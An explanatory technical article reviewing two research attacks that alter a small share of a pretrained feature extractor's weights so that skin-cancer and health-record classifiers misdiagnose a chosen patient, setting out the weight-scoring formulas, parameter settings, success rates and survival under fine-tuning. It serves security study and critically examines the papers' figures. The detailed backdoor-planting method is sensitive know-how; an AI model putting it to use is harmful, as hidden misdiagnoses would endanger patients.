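# Small weight changes that force chosen misdiagnoses in medical image classifiers

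## How medical image classifiers are built from pretrained models

A medical image classifier is a computer program that takes an image, such as a photograph of a skin lesion or a chest X-ray, and returns a diagnosis from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks. A neural network's output depends on its weights, which are stored numbers, often millions of them, so anyone who can change the weights can change the diagnoses. A weight attack deliberately changes them to make the classifier misdiagnose an image the attacker has chosen while still working more or less normally on everything else.

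Zhang, Ji and Wang (2017), in *Modular Learning Component Attacks*, carried out such an attack on a classifier that distinguished melanoma, a malignant skin cancer, from nevus, a harmless mole, with 80.4% accuracy. They altered a small part of the weights (less than 0.33%, by one of the paper's figures) so that the classifier labelled a chosen malignant lesion benign. On other images, the altered and original classifiers disagreed in only about 3% of cases, so accuracy could change by about three percentage points at most. A hospital that tested the altered classifier would therefore have measured an accuracy between 77% and 84% and had little reason for suspicion, while the patient with melanoma might have gone without prompt treatment.

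### From image to diagnosis

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a fixed offset, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. A training program sets the weights. It compares the network's output for an image with the correct label, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, adjusts each weight slightly in that direction, and repeats this over many images.

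A trained classifier has two parts, a large feature extractor, f, followed by a small classifier head, g. The feature extractor turns an image x into a list of numbers, called features, which record properties such as texture and colour. The head turns these features into a diagnosis, so the whole classifier is g(f(x)). *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) uses this notation, but Zhang, Ji and Wang swap the two letters.

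Both of these attack papers modelled their target on a well-known design by Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017), in *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*. Esteva and colleagues started with Inception v3, a Google network already trained on about 1.28 million ImageNet photographs of objects in 1,000 categories. They replaced its last layer, which sorted pictures into those categories, with a new one for skin disease. Then they continued the training on their own collection of 129,450 clinical images, except for 1,942 biopsy-labelled images that they kept for testing.

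The finished network takes an image of 299 by 299 pixels and reduces it to 2,048 features. For each diagnosis the head computes a score,

z = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₂₀₄₈v₂₀₄₈ + b,

where the v are the features, the w are that diagnosis's own weights and b is an offset. A function known as softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Esteva and colleagues trained their head on 757 narrow disease classes and summed the probabilities to get broader ones, so that the probability of melanoma is the total over its subtypes. On a three-way division into benign, malignant and non-neoplastic lesions (conditions that are not growths, such as inflammation) the network reached 72.1%, against 65.6% and 66.0% for two dermatologists who judged a subset of the images. They call this comparison inconclusive, since biopsies had not confirmed all the labels. Their stronger evidence comes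 from biopsy-proven images, on which the network matched at least 21 dermatologists.

The extractor is much larger than the head. Ji and colleagues count 23,851,784 weights in Inception v3, and about 21.8 million of these remain as the extractor once the original head for 1,000 categories is removed. A new head that chose among three diagnoses from 2,048 features would need only 6,144 weights and three offsets. A developer who downloads the extractor and builds such a head has produced well under a thousandth of the finished system's weights and offsets.

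### Why developers start from other people's weights

Transfer learning is the reuse of weights from one task as the starting point for another. It is used in medicine mainly because data is scarce. Patient groups are small, expert labels are expensive, and a network that starts from random weights needs many labelled images. Kim, Cosa-Linan and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer learning for medical image classification*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most of them used very small datasets. Reuse also shortens training and reduces the hardware needed. It works because the early stages of image recognition are much the same across tasks. A network that has learned to detect edges and textures in photographs of dogs and furniture can use the same features to classify skin moles.

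The developer can then either freeze the extractor and train only the head, or fine-tune the whole network, as Esteva and colleagues did. Freezing takes less computation because f processes each image only once and further training adjusts only a few thousand numbers. In fine-tuning, training on the medical images adjusts every weight in f and g together. In the review by Kim and colleagues, 38 studies used only a frozen extractor with a new head and 27 updated all the weights. (The review calls the second approach "fine-tuning from scratch", although it starts from pretrained values.) Another 46 tried several approaches, and the rest used variants in between. Kim and colleagues recommend the frozen extractor because it needs less computation and, in their reading, predicts as well. *Accurate segmentation of neonatal brain MRI with deep learning* reports no consensus on which is better, and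 suggests that much depends on how similar the old and new tasks are.

The choice matters for security. If the developer trains only the head, the extractor used in the clinic has exactly the weights the supplier provided, including any alterations. Fine-tuning the whole network changes all the weights, but it may not remove an alteration. *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* (Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto, 2022) notes that fine-tuned medical networks stay close to their pretrained originals, and the larger ones change least.

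Pretrained models are reused often enough to make this a practical concern. Ji and colleagues searched the code-sharing site GitHub for machine learning projects active in 2016 and found that 2,220 of 16,167, or 13.7%, used at least one of five popular pretrained image networks. The practice continues with newer models. *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026) describes general-purpose vision models as routine feature extractors in medical imaging, and *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) trains a head on the frozen image part of MedGemma, an openly available medical model. According to Ji and colleagues, an altered extractor can enter such a system in two ways. A developer may choose it when first building the classifier, perhaps from among several variants of the same model, or may install it later as an update, which developers are tempted to do without much inspection.

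### Four ways to make a classifier err

Changing the weights is one of several ways to attack a medical classifier, and these attacks differ mostly in what the attacker needs access to.

The best-known attack, called evasion, changes the input image rather than the model. The attacker adds a faint disturbance, often invisible to a person, that pushes the image across the boundary between two diagnoses. Minagi and colleagues computed a single disturbance that works on many images. At a strength of 4% of the average image, it changed the label of roughly 80% of skin lesion test images in a fine-tuned Inception v3, and of about 70% and 30 to 50% in two other networks. They needed the fine-tuned model to compute the disturbance, but they could use ordinary photographs instead of medical images. An attacker would also need to alter each targeted image between the camera and the classifier.

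Data poisoning happens much earlier, when the attacker adds false or mislabelled examples to the training set. The developer's own training then produces faulty weights. The attacker needs access to the data before training but not to the finished model. The aim may be to lower overall accuracy or to cause wrong diagnoses for particular inputs.

In a third type of attack, the altered model misclassifies any image that contains a trigger pattern, such as a white square in one corner. The attacker must influence the model or its training to plant this response, and must also influence the image at the time of use to add the trigger. Ji and colleagues cite an example by Liu and colleagues (2018), who crafted the compromised system and the manipulated inputs together. Once planted, the response can be used on any number of patients, provided that someone adds the trigger to their images.

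A weight attack on a single target image needs no mark on the image, and nobody has to tamper with anything at the clinic once the altered weights are in place. The attacker must obtain the image the clinic will use in advance and must be able to write to the weights at some point, whether in a file on its way to the developer, in an update, or in the memory of the running machine. The 2018 attack also needs a reference image, which is one example of the diagnosis the attacker wants the model to give. Ji and colleagues assume no knowledge of the head or of the developer's fine-tuning method or data, although the 2017 attack did use part of the training data. Ji and colleagues allow for some noise and blur in the target image, but a new photograph of the same lesion from another angle may differ by more than that.

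Terms in the literature overlap somewhat. Ji and colleagues call the target image the "trigger", though it carries no pattern. They also class their attack as a special type of targeted poisoning, even though it edits weights and leaves the training data unchanged.

### How researchers score an attack

Three measures recur in the experiments, and an invented example shows how they differ. Suppose a classifier labels lesions benign or malignant and is right on 800 of 1,000 test images. An attacker makes 50 attempts. Each attempt starts from the genuine weights, targets one malignant lesion that the genuine classifier diagnoses correctly, and produces one altered copy of the model. In 48 of the 50 attempts, the altered copy labels the targeted lesion benign.

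The attack success rate is the number of successful attempts divided by the number of attempts, here 48/50 or 96%. Each attempt alters a copy of the model to misdiagnose one image, so the rate measures how reliably the attacker can produce such a copy, not the share of patients that one altered model misdiagnoses.

Misclassification confidence is the probability that the altered model assigns to the wrong diagnosis. If one of the copies gives its malignant target lesion a probability of 0.85 for benign and 0.15 for malignant, the misclassification confidence is 0.85. A clinic might send doubtful cases to a dermatologist, but an error made with 0.85 confidence would probably not look doubtful.

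The accuracy gap is the difference in accuracy between the genuine and altered models on ordinary images. If the genuine model is right on 800 of the 1,000 images and the altered copy on 797, the gap is 0.3 percentage points. That is too small to notice in a routine test, because a different random sample of 1,000 test images would often shift the measured accuracy by a point or more. Ji and colleagues add that training the same network twice on the same data gives slightly different models. The invented figures are realistic. At one setting, their attack on a skin cancer classifier had a 98% success rate, a confidence of 0.865 and a gap of 0.3 percentage points.

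However, the altered copy can change more diagnoses than the accuracy gap shows. It might be newly wrong on 12 images and newly right on 9, which is the same net loss of three, but 21 patients would receive a different diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured the share of images on which the two models disagreed, which they called the classification flipping rate. In this example it is 2.1%, seven times the accuracy gap, so a flipping rate in one paper is not directly comparable with an accuracy gap in another.

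### What counts as a small change

A "small" change to the weights may mean that the attacker altered a small share of them, altered only a few, or moved none of them very far. An edit can be small in one of these senses and large in another. For example, altering 0.33% of the 23.9 million weights in Inception v3 means changing about 79,000 numbers. Altering twenty weights would change less than 0.0001% of them.

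The size of each change also depends on how it is measured. Adding 0.001 to a weight of 0.5 increases it by 0.2%, but adding 0.001 to a weight of 0.0005 triples it. A minimal change in storage can also be an enormous change in value. Computers often store a weight as 32 binary digits, and a bit flip, which changes one digit from 0 to 1 or back, can turn 0.5 into 0.50000006 or into a number with 39 digits, depending on which digit changes. A simple check for implausibly large weights would catch the 39-digit number but miss 79,000 changes of 0.001.

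## The 2017 experiment: changing 0.33% of a skin cancer model's weights

In August 2017 Zhang and colleagues reported that they could make a skin cancer classifier misdiagnose a chosen patient in 100% of attempts by changing fewer than 0.33% of the weights in its pretrained feature extractor, each by less than 0.001. The preprint's detailed results do not show all three figures being achieved at once. That October the same three researchers, Ji, Zhang and Wang, presented a variant of the attack at a security conference. Their conference paper, *Backdoor Attacks against Learning Systems*, describes an attack on the same extractor that used nearly the same method but changed many more weights. It gives a better idea of what changes of 0.001 can do.

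### What the attacker has and lacks

In both papers, the attacker starts with the genuine extractor, which anyone can download, and the target image, which shows a malignant lesion. The attacker also has part of the developer's training data, by default half of it, with diagnoses. The papers call this data the reference set, which serves a different purpose from the single reference image in the 2018 attack. They justify this access by arguing that medical training sets often mix public and private images, so an outsider could obtain the public part.

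The attacker does not know what kind of head the developer will attach to the extractor, or whether the developer will train only that head or fine-tune the whole network. The attacker also does not know which images of other patients the developer will use to test the system. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe the attack as needing no prior knowledge of how the system is built or trained. This somewhat understates what the attacker knows, because someone who holds half the training images and their labels knows what the system is for, which diagnoses it distinguishes and what its inputs look like. The 2018 attack does not need the developer's data.

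### How the attack chooses its weights

An extractor alone gives no diagnosis, so an attacker cannot tell directly whether changing one of its weights would make the target lesion look more benign. The attacker therefore adds a stand-in head and trains it on the reference set while keeping the extractor frozen. This head can be as simple as one layer of scores followed by softmax, and it need not resemble the one the developer will use. Zhang and colleagues first tried to do without a stand-in head by measuring how close the target's features were to those of an average example of each diagnosis. This worked poorly on image networks, which they attributed to the large number of features and the complexity of the classifiers.

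With the stand-in head in place, the attacker scores every weight w in the extractor. For an image x and a diagnosis y the score is

Δ(w) = ∂σ_y/∂w − Σ ∂σ_y′/∂w,

where σ_y is the stand-in classifier's output for diagnosis y and the sum runs over all the other diagnoses y′. The derivative ∂σ_y/∂w is the rate at which that output rises as w increases. A large positive score for the target image and the diagnosis "benign" means that raising w pushes the image towards benign, and a large negative score means that lowering w does so. Suppose a weight has a score of 5. Raising it by 0.001 then widens the lead of "benign" by about 0.005, which is nothing much by itself, but thousands of such nudges in the same direction add up.

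The subtraction in the formula matters only if the outputs are raw scores. If they are probabilities, which always sum to 1, any rise in one output equals the total fall in the others, so the subtraction only doubles the first term. The paper describes σ both ways, and the ranking of the weights makes sense in either case.

A weight that strongly affects how the model classifies the target image may also affect how it classifies other images. The attacker wants weights that affect the target but have little effect on other images, and the two papers find them differently. In the conference paper, Ji and colleagues measure each weight's side effects by computing the same score for the images in the reference set and adding up the absolute values. They then select weights that rank in the top 30% of their layer for influence on the target and in the bottom 30% for side effects. They rank weights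 within each layer because weights in different layers tend to differ in scale.

Zhang and colleagues found that side-effect measures of this kind did not carry over well to images outside the reference set. They replaced them with the size of the weight itself, on the reasoning that a weight close to zero contributes little to most outputs. For each layer they calculate a threshold,

r = mean of |w| − α × standard deviation of |w|,

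and only weights smaller than r in absolute value are eligible. The attacker sets α, normally at 0.75. In a layer where the average absolute weight is 0.04 and the standard deviation is 0.03, for example, the threshold would be 0.04 − 0.75 × 0.03 = 0.0175. This is not a severe test. If the weights of a layer followed a bell curve around zero, about 27% of them would pass. Most of the selection happens in the next step, when the attacker takes from the eligible weights only those with the largest scores for the target image.

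This rule weakens the claim that the changes are small. It selects the smallest weights in each layer, so many of the changes may be large compared with the weights they alter.

Every selected weight moves by the same amount, ε, up or down according to the sign of its score. The papers call ε a threshold on the size of the changes, but it is their actual size, since each weight moves by the full amount. The attacker then recalculates the scores and selects again, because a weight that hardly mattered before may become important once others have changed. In the conference paper, no weight moves twice, and the process stops when the stand-in classifier gives the target image the diagnosis the attacker wants or when no eligible weights remain. In the preprint, the process continues until no eligible weights remain. Both papers also describe a version for several target images, which adds up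 the scores across the targets before ranking the weights, but the experiments used only one target at a time.

### The test on skin lesions

Zhang and colleagues took 2,341 biopsy-confirmed images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration's public archive, 708 of melanoma and 1,633 of nevus. They used three quarters for training and held back the rest. Their genuine classifier was right on 80.4% of the held-back images, which made it useful but far from excellent, since a program that always answered "nevus" would have been right on about 70%.

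Each trial began with a melanoma image from the held-back quarter. The researchers, playing the attacker, altered the extractor to embed that image. Then, playing the developer, they built the classifier on the altered extractor, fine-tuned the whole network on all the training images, and checked whether it classified the target lesion as benign. The attack had to still work after further training of every weight, half of it on images the attacker had never seen. The researchers ran 156 trials for each set of experiments.

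The preprint's most detailed results compare three values of α. A higher value means a stricter rule, which admits only weights closer to zero.

| α | Attack success rate | Misclassification confidence | Disagreement on other images | Weights changed, per thousand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75.7% | 0.67 | 3.34% | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 99.9% | 0.76 | 3.26% | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 66.7% | 0.70 | 3.62% | 0.44 |

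The attack succeeded almost every time at the middle of the three settings, but failed in a quarter to a third of the trials at the other two. An attacker who could not see the developer's finished system would have to find the best setting by testing the attack on an imitation of that system, which the reference set makes possible.

### How many weights changed, and by how much

The reported share of changed weights, 3.3 per thousand (0.33%), comes to about 79,000 weights if the model has the 23.85 million that Ji and colleagues give for Inception v3 in their 2018 paper. Some copies of the abstract print 3.3%, or about 787,000 weights, presumably because the per-thousand sign became a percent sign. The body of the preprint supports the lower figure, giving the share as below 0.33%.

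But the detailed results are lower again by a factor of ten. The table of results has 0.34 per thousand at the best setting, which is 0.034%, or about 8,100 weights. The summary of the skin cancer experiment likewise gives 0.03%, and the plot of the share of altered weights has an axis that ends at one per thousand. The likeliest explanation is that a decimal point slipped on the way to the abstract. In that case 79,000 overstates the number of altered weights and about 8,000 is nearer the truth. (Without the original ImageNet head both figures fall by almost a tenth.)

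In the abstract, Zhang and colleagues say each weight change was below 0.001, but the default value of ε in the experiment was 0.002. They report that the success rate rose from 52% at an ε of 0.00025 to about 80% at 0.002 and 100% at 0.004, so a change of 0.001 should have succeeded between 52% and 80% of the time. However, the 80% figure does not match the 99.9% in the table, which should describe the same default settings. The ε axis on the corresponding plot also runs to 0.04, ten times the largest value in the text.

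In the conference paper, Ji and colleagues tested a wider range of changes and separated the two ways of adapting a pretrained network. With ε at 0.001, the attack succeeded in about 50% of trials after the developer had fine-tuned the whole network. When the developer trained only the head, the rate was about 45 percentage points higher, or roughly 95%. With ε at 0.01, it reached 100% even after full fine-tuning. In both papers, changes of 0.001 gave the attacker roughly an even chance against a fully fine-tuned classifier, while near-certain success took changes of a few thousandths, or a hundredth in the conference version.

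This is also the clearest evidence in either paper on whether fine-tuning protects the developer. At 0.001, fine-tuning roughly halved the attacker's success, but an attacker who expects it can make each change larger.

Ji and colleagues altered 4.27% of the weights, or about a million if the same total count applies, which is far more than the preprint's attack altered. The selection rules probably explain the difference. Ji and colleagues' rule admits every weight in the top 30% on one measure and the bottom 30% on another, which lets many through, while the preprint's attack takes a limited number of the highest-scoring weights in each round. No experiment compared the two rules on the same images, so it is hard to say how much the rule contributed.

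The attack can change fewer weights if it changes each one more. In the preprint, it needed fewer weights as ε grew. The conference paper suggests that the size of the changes matters more than their number. Moving the selection cutoff from the 60th to the 80th percentile, which makes fewer weights eligible, lowered the success rate after full fine-tuning by about 25 percentage points. Raising ε from 0.00001 to 0.1 increased that rate from 10% to 100%.

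The effect of the threshold α is less clear. Zhang and colleagues write that a stricter threshold alters fewer weights, but in their table the share of altered weights rises from 0.33 to 0.44 per thousand as the threshold tightens. Perhaps weights very close to zero are less useful to the attacker, so the attack has to change more of them.

Both papers suggest that such small changes could pass for rounding differences when a model moves between platforms with different number formats. Whether they could depends heavily on the formats. Converting a weight of 0.01 from the common 32-bit floating-point format to the 16-bit one shifts it by at most about 0.000004, so a change of 0.001 is about 250 times the largest possible rounding error. Rounding in 8-bit formats is much coarser and could mask a change of that size. A developer who compares a suspect 16-bit file with a trusted 32-bit original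 should be able to see the alteration.

### What a success rate of 100% amounts to

Even if all 156 attempts succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as about 2%, because an attack that fails once in fifty attempts has roughly a 4% chance of succeeding 156 times in a row. The attack would still be very reliable at that rate, and the difference would hardly matter to a patient.

The 99.9% success rate in the table cannot be a plain count of successes over 156 trials, because a single failure would lower the rate to 99.4%. It may be an average over repeated runs, or a misprint of 100%.

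The trials were not fully independent either. A quarter of the 708 melanoma images is 177, so 156 trials would use most of the available targets if none recurred. In the conference paper, Ji and colleagues ran 200 trials but held back only a fifth of their 815 malignant images, or about 163, so some images must have been the target more than once. All the trials in both papers also used one extractor design and one image archive. The 100% figure therefore describes how reliably the attack worked on this classifier with these images. More trials of the same kind would not show how well it works with another hospital's camera or another network.

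The measured success rate also depends on which lesions count as targets, because a classifier that already misses a melanoma needs no attack. The genuine classifier in the conference paper recognised only 59.8% of the malignant lesions, so an attacker who picked malignant images at random and changed nothing would "succeed" about 40% of the time. The papers specify that the target must be truly malignant, but for the skin cancer trials they do not add that the genuine classifier must have diagnosed it correctly. The conference paper probably did apply this condition, since the smallest changes succeeded in only about 10% of trials, well below 40%. The preprint does not allow this check, because its lowest rate in the series for ε is 52% and it does not break down the genuine classifier's 80.4% accuracy by diagnosis. Some of that 52% could be ordinary error, which would make the attack with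 the smallest changes look more effective than it was but would not explain the near-perfect result.

### Confidence and the effect on other patients

At the best setting in the preprint, the altered classifier gave the target melanoma an average probability of 0.76 of being benign, leaving 0.24 for melanoma, the only other possible diagnosis. A clinic that took the more probable diagnosis would have sent a patient with that average score home. A more cautious clinic that referred every lesion with a melanoma probability above 0.2 would have referred the same patient. Because the attack doesn't give the wrong diagnosis a very high probability, the choice of referral threshold affects how much harm it does.

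For the other patients, the altered and genuine classifiers disagreed on 3.26% of images at this setting, or about 19 of the roughly 585 in the held-back quarter. The preprint's introduction puts the figure below 2.5%. Increasing ε sixteenfold, from 0.00025 to 0.004, raised the disagreement by less than one percentage point.

Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the randomness of training. This is plausible, and the weak link with ε supports it. If the alteration caused most of the disagreement, changes sixteen times as large would probably cause much more. The obvious control would have been to train the genuine classifier twice and count how often the two copies disagreed, but the paper doesn't report this figure. The 3.26% is therefore best treated as an upper estimate of the damage to other patients.

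In the conference paper, Ji and colleagues measured the side effects differently, by the change in overall accuracy and in the share of malignant lesions the classifier finds. For the attack that altered 4.27% of the weights by 0.001, they put the effect on accuracy below 2.06%. The side effects were smaller when the developer fine-tuned the whole network, so this training weakens the attack but also helps to conceal it. Larger values of ε could make the attack easier to detect. Between 0.00001 and 0.01, the loss of accuracy grew by less than a tenth of the genuine classifier's 76.1% accuracy, which means only that the additional loss stayed under about 7.6 percentage points. A loss near that limit would be visible in a routine test, and the attack reached 100% after full fine-tuning when ε was 0.01.

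### How much the attacker needs to know

To test whether an attacker needs to know the exact head, the researchers changed it without telling their simulated attacker, who kept using the same simple stand-in. They inserted up to four residual layers, which compute a correction and add it to their own input, between the extractor and the developer's original head. In the preprint, the success rate varied by about 10% across these versions, and the disagreement on other images rose gradually from about 2.7% to just under 4%. In the conference paper, success varied by less than 10% and the effect on accuracy was slightly greater. This is good evidence that the attacker need not know the exact head, but the test covers only one way of making the head more complicated, and four layers are few compared with the 46 in the extractor.

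The attack's success depended less than one might expect on how much training data the attacker had. When Ji and colleagues varied the attacker's share from 20% to 50% of the training set, the attack mostly succeeded in about 80% to 100% of trials. They suggest this is because each round of the attack estimates side effects from only a small random sample of the reference set. More data chiefly made the attack harder to notice, because the model's overall accuracy and its recognition of malignant lesions both fell less. Neither paper includes a skin cancer trial in which the attacker has none of the developer's data.

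### The same idea applied to health records

Zhang and colleagues tried a related attack on a system that uses no images and predicts a patient's diagnosis at the next hospital admission from past tests, prescriptions and diagnoses. Its feature extractor is a table that assigns 100 numbers, an embedding vector, to each of 2,761 medical events and then averages the vectors of the events in a patient's record. Using records of 5,642 patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of critical-care admissions, the researchers targeted predictions of heart failure, irregular heart rhythm, diabetes and disorders of fat metabolism. They altered the 20 vectors with the smallest values, or 0.7% of the total. When they changed every number by less than 0.004, over 75% of attempts succeeded, and fewer than 0.6% of other patients' predictions changed. When they allowed larger changes, averaging 0.023 for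 the most heavily altered number, every attempt succeeded. The attacker needed some records from the developer's training set. With 1,000 patients, about 22% of that set, success ranged from 73% to 94% depending on the disease and the type of classifier, and with 100 patients it ranged from 55% to 91%. The researchers state that they ran 50 trials per setting, which would make every success rate an even whole number. But the rates in their tables, such as 75.8%, 78.8% and 81.8%, are all multiples of one thirty-third, so each probably comes from 33 attempts, and a single attempt changes the rate by three percentage points.

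## The 2018 experiment: attacking a skin cancer classifier without its training data

The 2017 attacks required part of the developer's training data. In October 2018, Ji and colleagues presented an attack that requires none of it, only the public feature extractor, the target image and one reference image. They describe the aim as misdiagnosing the skin lesion images of "particular patients", but they showed only that the attack worked on particular image files and never tried it on a new photograph of the same lesion.

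### Two images instead of a training set

The attacker has none of the developer's data, so they cannot train a stand-in head the way the 2017 attacker did. Ji and colleagues assume that the attacker does not even know how many diagnoses the system distinguishes.

The new attack works on the features alone, so the attacker needs no diagnostic head. The head receives only the features, so if the target's features come to resemble the reference's closely enough, many different heads will give both images the same diagnosis. But without a head, the attacker can't check the diagnosis during the attack. The 2017 conference attack could stop once the stand-in classifier gave the wrong diagnosis, whereas this one stops when the target's features no longer change, whether or not they are close enough to the reference's to produce the same diagnosis.

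The reference image does carry some information about the developer's system, because it must show a diagnosis that the system can return. In the experiment, it came from the same archive as the developer's images. Ji and colleagues also describe a version of the attack that needs no reference image. It pushes the target away from its current classification without aiming for a particular new one. If the system has only two diagnoses, this is equivalent to choosing the wrong one. They report no skin cancer results for this version.

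### Noisy copies and stable features

Many of the 2,048 features hardly matter for any one image. To find those that do, the attacker makes noisy copies of the image and looks for features that stay large and steady across them. Each copy mixes the image with random noise:

ψ(x; m)[i] = m[i] · x[i] + (1 − m[i]) · η.

Here x[i] is the i-th number in the image (one colour value of one pixel), and η is a random number from a bell curve centred on zero. The mask m has a value m[i] between 0 and 1 for each of these numbers. Where m[i] is 1, the copy keeps the original value. Where it is 0, only noise remains. Where it is 0.75, the copy has three quarters of the original value plus a quarter of the noise.

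Equal noise everywhere would soon destroy the details on which the classification depends. The attacker therefore computes a mask that protects them, by finding the m that maximises

g₀(f(ψ(x; m)))[c] − α · ‖m‖₁.

In this expression f is the extractor, g₀ is its original head, and c is the category that this head gives the untouched image. The first term is the probability of c for the noisy copy, so it is high when the mask keeps whatever the classification needs. The second term subtracts the sum of all the mask values, multiplied by a constant α, so keeping anything else lowers the total. (The researchers write that the second term drives most of the mask towards 1. Subtracting the sum drives it towards 0, which also fits their stated aim of keeping as little as possible.)

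None of the original head's ImageNet categories is a skin disease. The mask therefore protects the pixels that lead the network to classify a lesion photograph as some everyday object, and these may not be the pixels that matter for a diagnosis. Since the attack works, either the two sets of pixels overlap enough or the choice of protected pixels matters little. A comparison with unmasked noise would have shown which explanation is right, but the paper doesn't include one.

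The attacker then runs the image and its noisy copies through the extractor and scores each feature i:

s_i(x) = μ_i / σ_i,

where μ_i is the feature's mean over the copies and σ_i is its standard deviation. A feature that averages 0.6 and varies by 0.05 scores 12, while one that averages 0.6 and varies by 0.3 scores only 2. The k features with the largest scores, ignoring the sign, are the image's salient features. The attacker does this for both images.

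A high score means that a feature is steady, but a steady feature may not help tell diagnoses apart. A feature that was large and steady in every skin photograph would score high for both images without distinguishing them. Ji and colleagues checked for this in a speech recognition system they also attacked, and found that the 64 most salient features of ten recordings tended not to overlap. They do not report the same check for skin lesions.

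### Choosing and changing the weights

The attacker next scores every weight w in one chosen layer for its influence on the target. The paper's term for this is positive impact:

φ⁺(w) = Σ_{i in I₊} ∂f_i(x₋)/∂w · s_i(x₊) − Σ_{i in I₋} ∂f_i(x₋)/∂w · s_i(x₋).

The target image is x₋ and the reference image is x₊. I₋ and I₊ are their sets of salient features, and f_i(x₋) is the target's i-th feature. The derivative is again the rate of change as w increases. Suppose raising w increases the target's value for one of the reference's salient features at a rate of 0.3 and lowers one of the target's own salient features at a rate of 0.1. If the reference's feature scores 10 and the target's scores 8, then φ⁺ = 0.3 × 10 − (−0.1) × 8 = 3.8. Raising w makes the target's features more like the reference's and less like they were originally. A feature that is salient for both images is weighted by the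 difference between its two scores.

The formula raises the target's values for the reference's salient features no matter how high they already are, so these values can overshoot the reference's. It doesn't include the difference between the two images' features, although Ji and colleagues describe it as shrinking that difference. Overshooting may be why very large updates made the attack less successful in their speech and face recognition experiments.

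A weight's side effects, or negative impact, are

φ⁻(w) = Σ_{i in I₊} |∂f_i(x₊)/∂w · s_i(x₊)|.

This adds up how strongly w affects the reference image's salient features. The absolute values keep effects in opposite directions from cancelling out. A single image represents every other patient here, which is a weak basis for the estimate. The 2017 attackers had hundreds of images for this, and Zhang and colleagues still found that such estimates generalized poorly to new images.

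As in the 2017 conference paper, a percentile cutoff, here called θ, determines which weights change. At θ = 0.95, a weight qualifies if the absolute value of its φ⁺ is in the top 5% of its layer and its φ⁻ is in the bottom 5%. If the two rankings were unrelated, 5% of 5%, or 0.25% of the layer, would qualify. The share would be about 12% at θ = 0.65 and 0.01% at θ = 0.99. The true shares are probably lower, because a weight that strongly affects one skin image is likely to affect another.

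Each qualifying weight then changes according to

w ← w + λ · φ⁺(w),

where λ, by default 0.001, scales the update. In the 2017 attacks all the selected weights moved by the same amount, but here the more influential ones move further. The attacker recalculates the salient features and all the scores for the altered extractor and repeats the procedure until the target's features settle or no weight qualifies. The same weight can change many times.

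### The test on 100 lesions

Ji and colleagues again used Inception v3 and took 3,239 biopsy-labelled images from the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration. The images fell into three groups: 815 malignant, 2,088 melanocytic (growths of pigment cells, such as moles) and 336 epidermal (growths of the outer skin layer). They used 80% of the images for fine-tuning and held back the rest, about 648. The genuine classifier was right on 77.2%. Always answering "melanocytic" would have been right on about 64%.

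For each trial, they picked a random target from the held-back images that the genuine classifier diagnosed correctly. This ruled out targets that were misdiagnosed from the start, which the 2017 preprint may have included. They also picked a random reference image, and the attack had to make the classifier give the target that image's diagnosis. After altering the extractor, they built the classifier on it, fine-tuned the whole network and checked the target's diagnosis. They tested 100 targets in each setting.

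Because the targets were chosen at random, most trials did not test whether the attack could hide a cancer. Only a quarter of the images are malignant, so perhaps 20 to 25 of the 100 targets were. In the other trials, the attack changed one benign diagnosis to another or caused a false alarm. The results are not broken down by diagnosis, but at a 98% success rate only two trials failed. Even if both failures were on malignant targets, the attack would have worked on about nine in ten of those.

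| θ | Attack success rate | Success on noisy copies | Misclassification confidence | Accuracy gap on skin images (points) | Accuracy gap on ImageNet (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 80% | 100% | 0.796 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.80 | 98% | 100% | 0.816 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 0.95 | 98% | 100% | 0.865 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 76% | 100% | 0.883 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Ji and colleagues give a confidence of 0.883 for θ = 0.95 in their text, but that figure is from the θ = 0.99 row of their table. The table and their summary of results both give 0.865 for θ = 0.95.

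At θ = 0.99 the success rate fell to 76%, which they attribute to a shortage of qualifying weights. They don't explain the 80% rate at θ = 0.65. Perhaps the looser rule admits many weights that also change the reference image's features, so the target moves towards features that are also changing. With 100 trials, a measured rate of 98% is compatible with a true rate between about 93% and almost 100%. The drops to 80% and 76% are too large to be due to chance.

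The accuracy gap narrows as θ rises, since fewer weights change and the changed ones have smaller side effects. A gap of 0.3 points means about two fewer correct diagnoses among the 648 held-back images, and 1.2 points means about eight. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Ji and colleagues did not measure how often the genuine and altered classifiers disagreed, so the number of changed diagnoses could be well above two. The ImageNet column matters to a developer who tests a downloaded extractor on its original task before using it. The genuine network correctly classifies 76.0% of the ImageNet test photographs, and an altered one would correctly classify about 75.9%.

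An attacker with only two images could not have produced this table, because the researchers found the best θ by experiment, and repeating that experiment takes a skin lesion classifier and test images. The attacker could get the images from public archives, or might manage without them, because θ = 0.95 was also the best setting in the speech and face recognition experiments, with success rates of 96% and 97%, and a λ of 0.001 suited all three systems. Still, the claim that the attack needs no data from the developer's field is better supported for calculating the changes than for choosing the settings.

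### Survival under fine-tuning

Ji and colleagues took every measurement in the table after fine-tuning, including the 98%. They also varied the length of fine-tuning. From 400 epochs onwards (an epoch is one pass through the training images), the success rate stayed at about 96% and the confidence at about 0.865, and the classifier's accuracy levelled off. With some 2,600 training images, 400 epochs amount to about a million image presentations. The researchers conclude that running fine-tuning to completion does not remove the threat.

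The alteration can survive fine-tuning even though fine-tuning changes every weight. With the training method the researchers used, a single step can move a weight by about 0.001, and there are many thousands of steps. The alteration probably survives because training corrects only errors on the training images. The target is not among those images, and the alteration hardly affects their diagnoses, so nothing in the training pushes the weights back towards their original values. Fine-tuning can still undo the alteration by accident. Random changes to the weights, which the researchers tried as a defence, did weaken the attack, but they also made the classifier less accurate.

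Such accidents seem more common in some layers than others. In the speech recognition system, fine-tuning tended to erase edits to the extractor's last layer. Edits to layers nearer the input had to be large to affect the features at all, and they reduced accuracy. Edits to a layer in between worked best.

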